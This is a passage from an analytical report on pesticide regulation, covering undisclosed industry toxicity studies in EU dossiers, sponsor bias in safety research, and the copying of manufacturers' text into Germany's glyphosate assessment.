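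American and European officials gave these company studies very different weight. In 2016 the EPA used studies of exposed children and other independent research to propose a safe dose of chlorpyrifos of 0.0012 to 0.002 micrograms per kilogram a day, depending on age. The European limit was based on a company-sponsored rat study of a different effect and was 500 to 800 times higher, at 1 microgram per kilogram a day. German children aged two to four took in an average of 0.126 micrograms per kilogram a day, which was about an eighth of the European limit but 74 times the EPA's proposed safe dose for one-year-olds. The European Union withdrew chlorpyrifos from the market in 2020 (Kalenik, Zaczek and Rodacka, 2026, *Chlorpyrifos and Chlorpyrifos-Oxon*).

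### American rules for pesticides and other chemicals

American law also requires pesticide companies to produce extensive safety data. The EPA both evaluates the data and makes the decision, whereas in Europe a rapporteur, two agencies and the Commission divide this work. The EPA can demand particular studies, as it did with fenamidone, and it publishes reviews that show where its scientists disagreed with the laboratory. However, *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* (Woodruff, Rayasam and colleagues, 2023) expresses concern that the EPA often waives its toxicity tests.

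The requirements are much weaker for new industrial chemicals than for pesticides. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a manufacturer must give the EPA any information it already has about a new chemical, but the law sets no minimum amount of data. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office reported an EPA estimate that only about 15% of notices for new chemicals included any health or safety test data. Congress amended the law in 2016 but still did not require a basic set of tests, although the EPA can request more data. The European Union's general chemicals law, REACH, requires manufacturers and importers to generate data on toxicity and exposure.

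The American rule gives a company a reason not to test, because a test costs money and might reveal a hazard that the company would then have to report. The unravelling argument does not help, because the assessor cannot infer a bad result from silence if there was no study. Woodruff and colleagues therefore want agencies to accept as a principle that a lack of data does not mean a lack of hazard, and they want the manufacturer to pay for the missing research. The EPA currently has to decide case by case whether to ask for more data, and each request requires staff time and a justification.

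### What Good Laboratory Practice can and cannot detect

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) exists because of a scandal in the United States. In the 1970s, federal officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, an Illinois contractor that tested chemicals for many large companies, had fabricated data. A jury convicted three former Industrial Bio-Test officials in 1983. Mie and Rudén note that many countries made GLP compulsory for company-funded safety studies after the discovery of such fraud.

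GLP requires a laboratory to document its methods and keep its raw data. A quality-assurance programme checks the work, and government inspectors visit the laboratory. Staff who abandon a study early must still write a final report and archive it. These rules make it much harder to invent results and let outsiders reconstruct a study years later. Mie and colleagues could reanalyse the chlorpyrifos study only because the laboratory had recorded each animal's measurements.

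Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) inspectors check how carefully a laboratory records its measurements, not whether it chose a sensitive rat strain or a sensible dose. The chlorpyrifos study complied with GLP even though its laboratory had failed to detect the effects of lead on behaviour. GLP also does not require the company to send a finished report to every regulator that might need it. Mie and Rudén see little point in inspecting a laboratory's records if the company can then withhold the whole study.

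Officials knew from the start that companies might withhold results. In 1976 John Quarles, then deputy administrator of the EPA, warned Congress that "valid test results indicating dangerous pesticide characteristics may be withheld from EPA". Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules addressed the quality of results rather than their disclosure. But GLP inspectors can obtain lists of the studies a laboratory has carried out. Mie and Rudén suggest comparing these lists with the dossiers companies have submitted, which could reveal withheld studies.

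### Whether results differ by sponsor

If company money affects the results, company-funded studies should find fewer harms than other studies of the same chemical. *Credibility of Scientists* (Sass 2006) collects several comparisons of the two. Sass worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigns for stricter regulation, but the comparisons came from other researchers, including some at the EPA.

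EPA scientists examined whether the weedkiller atrazine causes genetic mutations. Every study that companies had submitted to the agency was negative, while more than a dozen studies in scientific journals reported mutations. The companies may have selected or designed their studies to give negative results. Journals have a bias too, because scientists who find no effect may not publish. The difference shows that at least one set of studies was unrepresentative, but not which was closer to the truth.

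A second comparison, by Tyrone Hayes, covered studies of atrazine's effects on the reproductive development of frogs. All the studies that found no harm had funding from the manufacturer, while those that found harm had various funders, including industry. If funding made no difference, an association at least this strong would arise by chance about once in 110 cases (p = 0.009). Hayes's paper was part of a dispute over atrazine's safety.

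The difference was largest for bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. A review of 115 published studies of low doses found that over 90% of government-funded studies reported significant effects, but no industry-funded study did. According to the review, a likely reason was that many of the studies that found no effects had used a strain of rat unsuitable for research on oestrogen-like chemicals, and some industry-funded studies had ignored the results of their positive controls, groups of animals given a substance with a known effect. Because all 115 studies were published, companies withholding results cannot explain the whole difference.

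In the more recent case of glyphosate, Benbrook, Perry and colleagues (2021) report in *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides* that about 1% of the company tests for genetic damage that regulators relied on were positive. Nearly three-quarters of the published studies reported at least one positive test. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the first counts tests and the second counts studies, and a study with many tests has more chances of a positive result. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

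The kinds of test also differed. More than half of the company tests looked for mutations in bacteria, a method with limited sensitivity, and most of the negative ones dated from the 1980s and 1990s. Most of the positive published studies were newer and generally used more sensitive methods. The International Agency for Research on Cancer also gave much weight to studies of complete weedkiller products, which contain chemicals besides glyphosate. Much of the difference between the two percentages may therefore come from what the researchers tested and how, so the percentages do not show how large any funding bias is. Such bias remains possible, since one way funding can affect results is through the choice of an insensitive test.

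### The industry's reply

In *Chemical Safety Studies*, Conrad and Becker (2011) answered such criticism on behalf of the industry. James Conrad was a lawyer in private practice, and Richard Becker worked for the American Chemistry Council, a trade association. They accepted that funding can influence research and that scientists had documented this in drug trials, but pointed out that somebody pays for every study and that governments and campaign groups have interests too. They also argued that routine toxicity studies follow public guidelines and GLP, which reduce funding bias "to a large degree".

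The first argument is correct but incomplete. An academic who finds a hazard may win grants and attention, and a campaign group may raise more money. But a manufacturer can lose an entire product because of one study, and it usually pays for most of the evidence in a pesticide dossier. Independent scientists with different funders and prejudices can also check one another's work, while a company has the same interest in the outcome of every study of its own product.

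*European Food Safety Authority database for in vivo developmental neurotoxicity studies* (Mangas, Spilioti et al., 2025), a later paper by EFSA staff and colleagues, provides evidence that bears on the second argument. It compiled the EPA's reviews of 104 studies of effects on brain development. The EPA had rated 95 of them acceptable, but 69 of the 104 failed to meet some part of the test guidelines. Common problems with such studies included poorly trained technicians, highly variable data and missing information about methods. The EPA can still use a study that it rates unacceptable, as it did with the insecticide lambda-cyhalothrin. Since about two-thirds of the studies fell short of the guidelines in some respect, the existence of the guidelines is weak evidence that a particular study was sound.

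Conrad and Becker's argument about raw data is stronger. Companies routinely give regulators the full results of GLP studies, while university researchers often publish only a summary, which makes errors harder to find. Regulators have good reason to value the raw data, but the data help only if someone reanalyses them, and two decades passed before Mie and colleagues reanalysed those for chlorpyrifos.

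European policy is to judge a study by its quality rather than its funder. The European Commission's *Answer given by Mr Borg on behalf of the Commission* (2014) told the European Parliament that the system does not distinguish in advance between company-funded studies and others. It also described the official test guidelines as a high standard and said applicants should make clear when academic studies departed from them. This apparently neutral rule favours whoever can afford to run guideline studies, which for pesticides is nearly always the manufacturer.

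### Nine studies missing from European dossiers

Mie and Rudén compared American and European files for 35 complete studies of brain development that followed official guidelines. They excluded pilot studies and chemicals with no European application. When a study was missing from the latest European dossier, they searched the assessment reports, expert minutes and ECHA opinions to see whether officials had learned of it another way. They found no justification for any of the nine omissions.

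| Substance | Study's sponsor and date | How it came to light in the latest review | Effect on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abamectin | Syngenta, 2005, repeated 2007 | Austria, the rapporteur, requested it in 2016–18 | Lower safe doses and restrictions on some uses |
| Buprofezin | Unknown, about 2002 | Mie and Rudén told EFSA in 2022 | Unknown |
| Ethoprophos | Bayer, 2004 | EFSA noticed the gap in 2017 | Contributed to refusal of renewal in 2019 |
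| Fenamidone | Bayer, 2005 | Mie and Rudén told EFSA in 2022 | Potential |
| Fenamiphos | Bayer, 2004 | Mie and Rudén raised it in 2018 | None |
| Fluazinam | Ishihara Sangyo Kaisha, 2005 | EFSA or the rapporteur found it by 2021 | Potential |
| Glyphosate-trimesium | Syngenta, 2001 | Mie and Rudén told EFSA in 2022 | Potential |
| Pymetrozine | Syngenta, 2003 | Germany, the rapporteur, learned of it about 2017 | Contributed to a reproductive-hazard classification |
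| Pyridaben | Nissan Chemical, 2007 | Mie and Rudén told EFSA in 2022 | Potential |

The seven studies with an "actual or potential" effect on regulation include three with known effects and four with possible ones. Mie and Rudén counted an effect as potential if European officials could plausibly have based a safe dose on the study, or if the offspring showed effects at doses that did not make their mothers obviously ill. They set this low bar because the law requires companies to report potential harm. The figure for missing studies that demonstrably changed an outcome is three in 35.

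The proportion missing, 26%, is also an uncertain guide to pesticide studies in general, because the 35 studies were not a random sample and companies may treat other kinds of study differently. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 42%. Mie and Rudén did not show that the missing studies had worse results than the 26 that companies included, and they say that they cannot know the companies' reasons. The study of fenamiphos turned out to be fairly reassuring. The dossiers therefore had gaps, but the evidence does not prove that companies chose which studies to omit based on their results.

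From the same files, Mie and Rudén could compare the laboratory's NOAEL for the offspring with the regulator's in six cases. The regulator's was lower in four cases and never higher. For pymetrozine, for instance, the laboratory considered the lowest dose safe, while the EPA saw changes in the offspring's brains at every dose. In a fifth case the regulator accepted the laboratory's NOAEL but identified a more serious effect above it, and in the sixth the two agreed fully. Six cases are too few to give a reliable rate of disagreement, and regulators may simply be more cautious than laboratories.

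### A glyphosate study from 2001

Mie and Rudén had come across the problem through a study of glyphosate-trimesium, a salt of glyphosate that Syngenta once sold as a weedkiller. In 2001 Syngenta's laboratory in Cheshire gave pregnant rats 0, 10, 25 or 100 milligrams per kilogram a day, from the seventh day of pregnancy until 11 days after birth. On the fourteenth day after birth, offspring in the two higher dose groups moved 45–72% less than untreated ones. The mothers showed no harm at any dose.

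The laboratory noticed the drop in activity but dismissed it as "incidental" and gave 25 milligrams as the safe dose for the offspring. EPA scientists reviewed the study in 2005 and disagreed, because the effect was large and appeared in both sexes at both higher doses. They treated 25 milligrams as harmful and set the NOAEL at 10. At that time, the European acceptable intake for glyphosate-trimesium was based on a NOAEL of 21 milligrams from a different rat study. If European officials had used the EPA's figure with the same safety factor, they would have cut the limit by about half.

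They could not do so because they did not have the study. Mie and Rudén learned of it in March 2022 and told EFSA, which confirmed that no glyphosate dossier had ever included it. By then, products containing glyphosate-trimesium had left the market in Germany (in 2004) and Sweden (in 2007). But Syngenta had joined the group of companies seeking renewal for glyphosate and other salts.

The study's relevance to those other products depends on which part of glyphosate-trimesium affected the rats. The compound separates in water, and so in the body, into glyphosate and a trimesium ion. Either part, or both together, could have affected them. European authorities had decided some 20 years earlier not to use trimesium data to assess glyphosate, partly because the trimesium salt was much more poisonous in single doses. But at that time they had studies of both forms for every type of harm under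 review, whereas the glyphosate dossier contained no guideline study of brain development. Mie and Rudén argue that the companies could have attributed the effects to the trimesium ion, but should have made this case openly so that officials could judge it.

ECHA examined the study and confirmed the effects, but said it could not tell whether impurities had caused them. Mie and Rudén think ECHA mistook the water in the test substance for an impurity. ECHA also noted that nobody sold this salt any more, and left the effects out of its classification of glyphosate. EFSA's 2023 review found no sign that glyphosate itself is neurotoxic, but it acknowledged the effects of the unapproved salt and recommended that the applicants provide clarification. The missing study did not prevent glyphosate's renewal. It might well have mattered more in 2001, when farmers were still using the product the laboratory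 had tested.

### The duty to disclose and the companies' defence

Since the 1990s European law has required dossiers to contain "a full and unbiased report of the studies conducted", with a justification for anything left out. For dossiers submitted since 2014, the rules also explicitly require any information on potentially harmful effects. Until June 2011 companies with a product on sale had to notify authorities immediately of all new information on its potentially dangerous effects. Since then they have had a narrower duty to report information suggesting that the product no longer meets the conditions for approval.

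Bayer and Syngenta, which had each sponsored three of the nine studies, denied breaking these rules. Syngenta told the news agency AFP that it had complied with all European and Swiss data requests and that the studies were designed for American requirements, according to *Firms withheld pesticide toxicity data from EU* (2023). But the European rule covers studies that a company has conducted, whoever asked for them, and a rat's response to a pesticide is the same evidence in Europe as in the United States.

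Bayer's *Public Statement on Developmental Neurotoxicity Studies* says that the ethoprophos and fenamiphos studies were unfinished when the company submitted its dossiers in 2002, and that no rule covered results that arrived between submission and approval. Bayer says it nevertheless applied the standard for approved products and reported anything that could affect the assessment, but that the new studies added nothing that could. When it sold the two pesticides to the American company AMVAC in 2010, it handed over all the studies, and AMVAC submitted the later renewal dossiers.

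The defence is strongest for fenamiphos. EFSA eventually obtained the study and found no effect on the offspring's development apart from a change in a blood enzyme at the highest dose. AMVAC, which Bayer says held the study by then, had asked officials to waive any requirement for such a study instead of submitting it, and Bayer cannot easily be held responsible for that decision.

Bayer says that the results of the ethoprophos study agreed with an earlier study and had no bearing on the assessment. But an evaluation for the EPA in January 2005 found abnormal activity in male pups, even at the lowest dose, a conclusion the original report had apparently not drawn. EFSA later adopted this finding, which contributed to the refusal to renew the pesticide's approval. The word "undisclosed" only partly fits this study, because European officials evaluated it in April 2005, when Bayer was still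 the applicant, and reported no behavioural effects. The study was missing from AMVAC's 2016 dossier, which summarised the seven other studies of reproduction and development that officials had used for the first approval.

Bayer was itself the applicant in the latest review of fenamidone. It says that the law did not require a brain-development study and that it had told European authorities that one existed. In the dossier, Mie and Rudén found neither the study nor a justification for leaving it out, and they reported this to EFSA in 2022. Bayer may have told officials about the study some other way, but that would not have given them the results.

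Bayer also says the earlier law required companies to report only information that "suggests" a pesticide no longer meets the approval criteria. The wording in force when all nine studies appeared was broader and covered potentially dangerous effects. Mie and Rudén are toxicologists, and they say their paper is not a detailed legal analysis. But under Bayer's narrower reading, officials could not check a company's judgment of which results are important.

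Transfers of pesticides between companies explain only some of the missing studies. In five of the nine cases, the study's sponsor was also among the applicants for the latest renewal: fenamidone, fluazinam, glyphosate, pymetrozine and pyridaben. Other companies submitted the dossiers for abamectin, ethoprophos and fenamiphos, and Mie and Rudén could not tell whether the sponsors had failed to inform these companies of the studies or the companies had failed to pass them on.

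Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) took a position between the two sides. In its *Study on the transparent approval of plant protection products* (2023), it wrote that the law requires a brain-development study only when other evidence points to a possible effect, but that companies should generally submit every available study for scientific reasons. When it evaluates a pesticide, the institute routinely checks American and other foreign assessments for studies not submitted in Europe, though this can find only studies that a company has disclosed elsewhere.

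### What European authorities did next

Members of the European Parliament questioned the researchers, the companies and the agencies in July 2023 at the hearing *How to make sure that pesticide manufacturers disclose results of toxicity studies* (2023). Syngenta's representative, Alexandra Brand, said that the law asks only for relevant data and complained that requirements differ between countries. According to Kottmayer's *ENVI holds hearing on disclosing pesticide toxicity*, EFSA's director, Bernhard Url, said that the agency relies on the data available to it and would welcome an automated system for sharing data with the United States. The Parliament's Greens/EFA group drafted a mandate for a formal inquiry in its *Request for the setting up an inquiry committee on pesticides*.

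EFSA also pointed to a rule, in force since March 2021, that requires companies to notify it of new studies before starting them. The rule does not apply to earlier studies, on which most current approvals depend. Mie and Rudén knew of no case in which a European country had prosecuted a pesticide company for withholding a study, so a company that left out an old study apparently risked little more than having to submit it later. In the United States, by contrast, the drug company GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty in 2012 to withholding safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia and accepted a criminal fine of about $243 million.

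Authorities acted on some of the substances. When the European Union renewed its approval of abamectin in March 2023, it used lower safe doses based on the missing study, in which young rats had matured late. These doses ruled out or limited some earlier uses, such as on apples. According to PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, the Commission's agenda in December 2025 included draft decisions not to renew buprofezin and to extend the approval of fluazinam. The buprofezin draft does not by itself show that the missing study mattered, because the EU can refuse renewal on other grounds, as it did with fenamidone.

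Fluazinam remains the most contentious case. In the study its manufacturer left out, the EPA found delayed sexual maturation in male offspring at doses that did not harm the mothers. It also noted lower brain weights at the two higher doses but did not rely on them. Mangas and colleagues report that the EPA marked the study down for lacking positive-control data. People may also encounter fluazinam away from farms. One summer, researchers detected it on the grass at 12 of 24 playgrounds near orchards and vineyards in northern Italy, which shows exposure but not harm.

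After further research at Stockholm University, PAN Europe's *Fraud scandal in EU pesticide approval system* called for fluazinam's immediate withdrawal. A study's absence from a dossier does not by itself prove fraud. Antoine Bailleux, a professor of European law at UCLouvain, argued in Startmag's *In the EU a fungicide is used* that failing to report statistically significant effects on brain development would break European pesticide law whatever the motive, and that the approval should not go ahead without further checks.

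## Company text in the European assessment of glyphosate

The best-documented case of officials reusing a company's wording is the European assessment of glyphosate that ended in 2015. In March of that year, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classified glyphosate as a probable human carcinogen. Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR, said the same month that it was not carcinogenic, and EFSA agreed with BfR in November. Critics began to ask how much of the German report the manufacturers had written.

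### How BfR drafted the report

Germany was the rapporteur, and the applicants were a group of companies called the Glyphosate Task Force. Monsanto's European branch submitted the dossier on their behalf in May 2012. BfR assessed the risks to health, and the German Environment Agency reviewed published studies of harm to wildlife.

BfR's *Glyphosate* (2017) explains that the law requires applicants to submit summaries of their studies, and that the institute kept these summaries in the detailed part of its report "for reasons of transparency". BfR added its own comments in italics below each company study and put its overall assessment in a separate summary volume. The chapter on cancer also gave efficiency as a reason for leaving the companies' descriptions almost unchanged.

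The public commented on the draft in 2014. BfR revised it in January and March 2015 and responded to IARC's findings in an addendum that August. With the addendum and other additions, the report ran to 4,322 pages.

### Comparing the report with the dossier

Nine members of the European Parliament from the Socialist, Green and Left groups commissioned a systematic comparison of the companies' dossier with the authority's report. In *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste*, Weber and Burtscher-Schaden (2019) used WCopyfind, a program that finds matching passages in two documents, to compare the dossier with about 1,000 pages of the report on health, 400 on published environmental studies and 200 of summary. They read the matching passages and classed them as plagiarism if the report presented the companies' words as the authority's own. The copying they did not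 class as plagiarism included abstracts with a citation and comments that still carried the original author's name.

| Part of the report | Authority | Text copied from the dossier | Share of all text classed as plagiarism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company studies of health | BfR | 81.4% | 0% |
| Published studies of health | BfR | 72.8% | 50.1% |
| Published studies of the environment | Environment Agency | 2.5% | 0.1% |

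In the chapters on published health studies, 50.1% of the text was classed as plagiarism and another 22.7% was other copied text, for a total of 72.8%. BfR added most of the remaining 27.2% after the public consultation. BfR copied even more of the text on company studies, but it had told readers it would.

Politicians have misreported the 50.1%. The Left's *Study over half of the EU safety assessment for glyphosate is plagiarism* applied it to the whole safety assessment and put the amount of plagiarism at about 500 pages. The figure covers only the text on published studies, which took up about a fifth of the health volume. By Weber and Burtscher-Schaden's character counts, plagiarism made up about 10% of that volume, and copying of all kinds made up about 70%.

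Stefan Weber is a plagiarism researcher. Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, a biochemist at the Austrian environmental group Global 2000, had already criticised BfR's copying in a 2017 book. Their interest in the result matters little for the text matching, because they published their data and anyone can rerun the program. Calling the copying "plagiarism" involves more judgment, since it depends on what a reader would have understood.

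Their best evidence on that point comes from the introduction to the health volume. Under a heading about the rapporteur's approach, BfR described how it had evaluated the published literature. BfR took most of that description from Monsanto's account of its own method, leaving out the references to Monsanto. This misled at least one expert reader. In 2015 the epidemiologist Eberhard Greiser accused BfR before the German parliament of falsifying the content of studies, apparently unaware that the companies had written the passages.

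The Environment Agency worked from the same dossier as BfR, under the same law. It described its literature search in its own words, reported the companies' ratings of the studies, and added its own score for each study. The procedure therefore did not require BfR to copy the companies' text.

### Copied descriptions and copied judgments

Copying a judgment of whether a study is reliable is more serious than copying a description of the study. The judgment helps decide whether the study counts as evidence, while anyone with the original can check a description of its doses and results.

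A company's description of a study can still carry an error into an official report. In their dossier, the applicants wrote that a 2009 company study of glyphosate in mice had found no tissue changes caused by the treatment in any group, and that glyphosate did not cause cancer in mice. BfR reproduced this as the applicants' text, then added in its own comment that malignant lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, had not increased. But there were no cases in the untreated group and one, two and five cases in the groups given low, medium and high doses. In March 2015 BfR corrected its comment to mention a weak increase that was not statistically significant. Five months later it reported that the increase with dose was statistically significant.

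The choice of statistical test can produce such a reversal. Suppose the groups are equal in size. In a comparison of only the highest dose with no dose, five cases distributed at random would all land in the same group about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. A trend test uses all four groups, and eight cases distributed at random among them would lean this strongly towards one end of the dose range only about 1.5% of the time. According to Weber and Burtscher-Schaden, the companies had not applied the test that the official guidelines recommend.

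The dossier rated published studies on the Klimisch scale, on which 1 means reliable without restriction, 2 reliable with restriction, 3 not reliable and 4 impossible to rate. The scale is named after a scientist at the chemical company BASF, and its top score requires Good Laboratory Practice, which academic laboratories seldom follow. The companies gave a 3 to every study that linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma in people, and BfR copied each of these ratings. After one of them, the dossier criticized the study under a heading that identified the criticism as a Monsanto review by John Acquavella and Donna Farmer. BfR kept the criticism but changed the heading to "Additional comments", which made Monsanto's objections look like the government's.

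BfR's report contained 58 Klimisch ratings, each with the same score and remarks as in the companies' dossier. Even if an independent reviewer would agree with 95% of the companies' ratings, the chance of agreement on all 58 would be only about 5%. BfR therefore probably did not rate the studies afresh, though this does not make the ratings wrong.

### The replies from BfR and EFSA

BfR replied that it had followed normal procedure. In a September 2017 press release, *Glyphosate assessment*, it argued that authorities worldwide incorporate passages from applicants' documents after critical review, and that Europe had assessed more than 450 other pesticides in the same way. The law does not require officials to run their own experiments. BfR's *Unfounded allegations against scientific assessment authorities* adds that the same practice applies to medicines, biocides and other chemicals.

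BfR also said that its staff had reviewed the original studies. According to BfR, they had deleted many passages that were false or scientifically unsound, replaced or supplemented interpretations they did not accept, and seen no reason to rewrite correct statements. When the 2019 comparison appeared, BfR called the report an in-house draft and denied any deliberate deception. The trade magazine Seed World reprinted its reply. BfR's president, Andreas Hensel, had already told the European Parliament that such documents pass between authorities and follow administrative standards, not those of a scientific paper.

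Finally, BfR said that its cancer conclusion rested mainly on the August 2015 addendum, for which its staff had re-examined the original studies, rather than on the earlier draft report. Experts from the member states, IARC, the EPA and other bodies then discussed the addendum.

In a September 2017 statement, EFSA supported BfR and called it normal and necessary for parts of a company's dossier to appear in the draft (EFSA, 2017). A rapporteur that agrees with a summary or an evaluation may adopt the text directly, but EFSA said that the glyphosate report contained many changes to the companies' wording. The draft then went through a public consultation and a peer review by more than 70 experts from public bodies in the member states and Norway.

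These replies are a reasonable answer to the charge that nobody checked the companies' work. EFSA did disagree with the applicants on one point, deciding that limits for glyphosate in food should take account of short-term health effects. The replies are much weaker on authorship. BfR could have marked the copied passages with almost no effort. Weber pointed out in *Expert opinion on adherence to the rules of good scientific practice* (2017) that rapporteurs were already supposed to separate their own conclusions from the applicant's under a European Commission template. Germany's agriculture ministry had also incorrectly told parliament in 2015 that BfR staff had written all the assessments in the relevant chapters.

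José Tarazona, the head of EFSA's pesticides unit, told the European Parliament that readers could find the rapporteur's comment on every relevant study. But he took his examples from the chapters on company studies, where nobody had alleged plagiarism. Tarazona later said on German television that the summary volume contained no copied text. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden found that 11.4% of the volume matched the dossier, including much of the volume's summary of published cancer studies. Unmarked copying weakens peer review, because reviewers who mistake a company's judgment for a government's don't know to treat it more sceptically.

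The companies had another chance to influence the wording. Novotny (2022) reports in a highly critical review, *Glyphosate, Roundup and the Failures of Regulatory Assessment*, that EFSA let industry representatives, but not campaign groups, see its 2015 conclusion before publication. EFSA said that companies' corrections at this stage were normally limited to factual errors and typos.

### A check of 25 other pesticides

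To test the claim that copying was common, the Bavarian broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk compared 25 other European assessments, drafted by various national authorities, with the manufacturers' applications. It published the results in December 2018. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden report that it found unattributed copying in 15 of the assessments. The journalists concentrated on the chapters about human health, according to *Rapporteur Member States routinely lift text from industry applications without indicating source*, a summary by GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops.

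The result supports BfR's statement that it had done what others did. It also suggests that authorities could avoid the practice, since the broadcaster did not report it in the other ten. Matching text cannot show whether officials checked a passage before adopting it. EFSA's director, Bernhard Url, told the journalists that his agency assumes the national authority has checked, but an anonymous insider told them that authorities lack the time to check every study.

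Workload could plausibly explain the copying. BfR told a parliamentary hearing that it carried out 3,500 assessments a year (Agence Europe, *PEST special committee on evaluation of pesticides suggests no longer allowing industry*), and Tarazona said the glyphosate studies ran to several hundred thousand pages. An overworked authority that receives a ready-made evaluation is in much the same position as the regulator in Agrell and Gautier's model of soft capture. At the same hearing, several members of parliament wanted to stop companies from choosing which country acts as rapporteur for a new pesticide.

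### Why IARC and the regulators disagreed

IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer and how strong the evidence is. It does not estimate how many people will develop cancer from spraying weeds or eating treated crops. For glyphosate, IARC found limited evidence of cancer in humans, sufficient evidence of cancer in animals and strong evidence of damage to genetic material. "Limited" means studies found a credible link but could not rule out chance or other causes.

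The distinction between hazard and risk, often used to explain the disagreement, accounts for only part of it. The EPA's view that glyphosate raises no health concerns when people follow the label is about risk, and it could be true even if IARC is right. But the EPA has also concluded that glyphosate is "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", and EFSA that it is unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. Both of these conclusions are about hazard, as IARC's is. ECHA, which does not consider exposure in its classifications, also decided in 2017 not to classify glyphosate as a carcinogen. According to an Irish minister's statement in the record of the Oireachtas (2017), Ireland's parliament, every member of ECHA's committee supported this opinion, and both European agencies had considered IARC's report in detail.

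The two sides also used different evidence. Novotny notes that IARC used only published research and publicly available government reports, whereas regulators relied mainly on unpublished company studies. Company and published tests for genetic damage gave such different results that the choice of evidence alone could lead to different conclusions. IARC also considered complete weedkillers, while the European assessment concentrated on glyphosate itself. These differences would have existed even if BfR had written its whole report itself.

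For the mouse tumours, however, IARC and BfR used some of the same evidence. IARC found sufficient evidence of cancer in two company studies that BfR had first cited as reassuring. When BfR reanalysed the company mouse studies, it confirmed eight statistically significant increases in tumours with dose. It had missed seven of them because it had relied on the companies' statistics.

BfR still attributed the increases to chance. It had some grounds for this, because twelve long-term studies of rats and mice, each covering both sexes and many kinds of tumour, will produce some false alarms. Critics answer that the same tumours recurred: malignant lymphoma in three studies, kidney tumours in three and a cancer of the blood vessels in two. They also argue that, under European rules, increases in two independent animal studies should be enough to classify a substance as a carcinogen. Toxicologists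 could disagree about this without any company influencing them.

The copying most directly affected the assessment of the human evidence. IARC regarded studies of non-Hodgkin lymphoma as limited evidence that glyphosate causes cancer, while BfR used the companies' ratings in its report to dismiss the studies that reported an increased risk.

### Whether copying changed the conclusion

Weber and Burtscher-Schaden conclude that the copying influenced BfR's verdict and helps explain why it contradicted IARC. They are right about the draft, as the mistake over the mouse tumours shows, but their case is weaker for the final European conclusion, which an error in the draft may not have affected. EFSA made a similar point after the scientist Christopher Portier and 95 others criticised the assessment in an open letter in November 2015. It objected that the letter did not always distinguish between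 Germany's proposal, the experts' discussion and EFSA's own conclusion.

Later events suggest that the copying made little difference to the outcome. BfR kept its conclusion after correcting the tumour statistics, although an institute may be reluctant to reverse a result it has already announced. For the next renewal, France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden jointly replaced Germany as rapporteur. In 2022 ECHA again decided that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen, and in 2023 EFSA identified no critical areas of concern, though it listed some data gaps. The US EPA reached the same conclusion about cancer in a separate review.

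These comparisons are much less informative about the effect of relying on company studies. BfR lists eight authorities and expert bodies that saw the original data and agreed with BfR, but they had largely the same data, most of which the manufacturers had paid for. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than eight separate sets of experiments would be.

### The Williams review and its retraction

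Company judgments can also reach officials through scientific journals. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro concluded in a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* that glyphosate and Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup posed no significant health risk to people. Other publications have cited the review more than 1,200 times.

Monsanto gave the three scientists its unpublished studies, and the review acknowledged this. Whether the company's staff also wrote some of the text is disputed. In a 2015 email made public in court cases over Roundup, a Monsanto manager suggested that the company could write articles for academics, who would "just edit and sign their names". According to Novotny, the manager described this as a strategy Monsanto had used before, and the 2000 review was an earlier example. New York Medical College looked into the allegation in 2017 and, after what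 the journal *Science* called a quick review, found no evidence for it.

The Glyphosate Task Force's dossier cited the Williams review directly. Weber found that the review also entered the European assessment less visibly, through Larry Kier's survey of research on genetic damage. Kier, a former Monsanto employee who had become a consultant to the company, relied on the review for studies published up to 2000 and evaluated later ones himself. The task force included his survey in the dossier under his name. BfR then copied about 94% of its own chapter on genetic damage from the dossier and left out Kier's name.

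EFSA (2017) stated in June that ghostwriting, if proved, would not affect its conclusion. It argued that the Williams review and a later one by Kier and a co-author were two of about 700 references on toxicity to mammals, and that officials had the original company studies and their raw data. EFSA added that the reviews disclosed their links to industry, so its experts knew about those links. The first argument is convincing for the company studies. The second is not, because disclosing that Monsanto supplied data does not tell readers that Monsanto may have written the text.

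The journal retracted the review in November 2025. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) oppose the decision but list the grounds given by the co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg. He cited possible ghostwriting by Monsanto employees, misrepresentation of who had contributed, undisclosed conflicts of interest, and the review's reliance on Monsanto's unpublished studies and omission of other long-term studies that existed by 1999. The only surviving author had not answered his questions. Van den Berg took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

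In July 2026, Borgert and 65 co-authors called on the journal to reverse the retraction. They argue that the notice identified no scientific error and relied on emails that had been public for eight years. The missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so the company could not have shared them, and the review had disclosed this limit. Later reviews that included those studies reached similar conclusions. Borgert's group also objects that the decision followed Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes's 2025 paper on ghostwriting, which had funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund. The group links the fund to litigation campaigns against industry.

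Many of the 66 have interests of their own. Ten, including Borgert, disclosed recent employment, consulting or legal and regulatory work connected with glyphosate or with parties that have an interest in it. Others work for, or have retired from, Dow or consulting firms. Some of the support they cite is also less independent than it looks. Helmut Greim, one of the 66, was the lead author of a 2015 review they rely on. Gary Williams was the lead author of another, a 2016 report by "four independent expert panels", and his co-authors included Acquavella, whose criticism, written for Monsanto, had appeared in the European dossier.

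Their point about the competitors' studies is still a good one, because the authors could not have hidden results they had never seen. But it also means that the review could cover only the company studies that Monsanto could supply. Even if the conclusion has held up, as they claim, the complaint about authorship remains, because a journal can withdraw an article when readers were misled about who wrote it.

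### Glyphosate in late 2026

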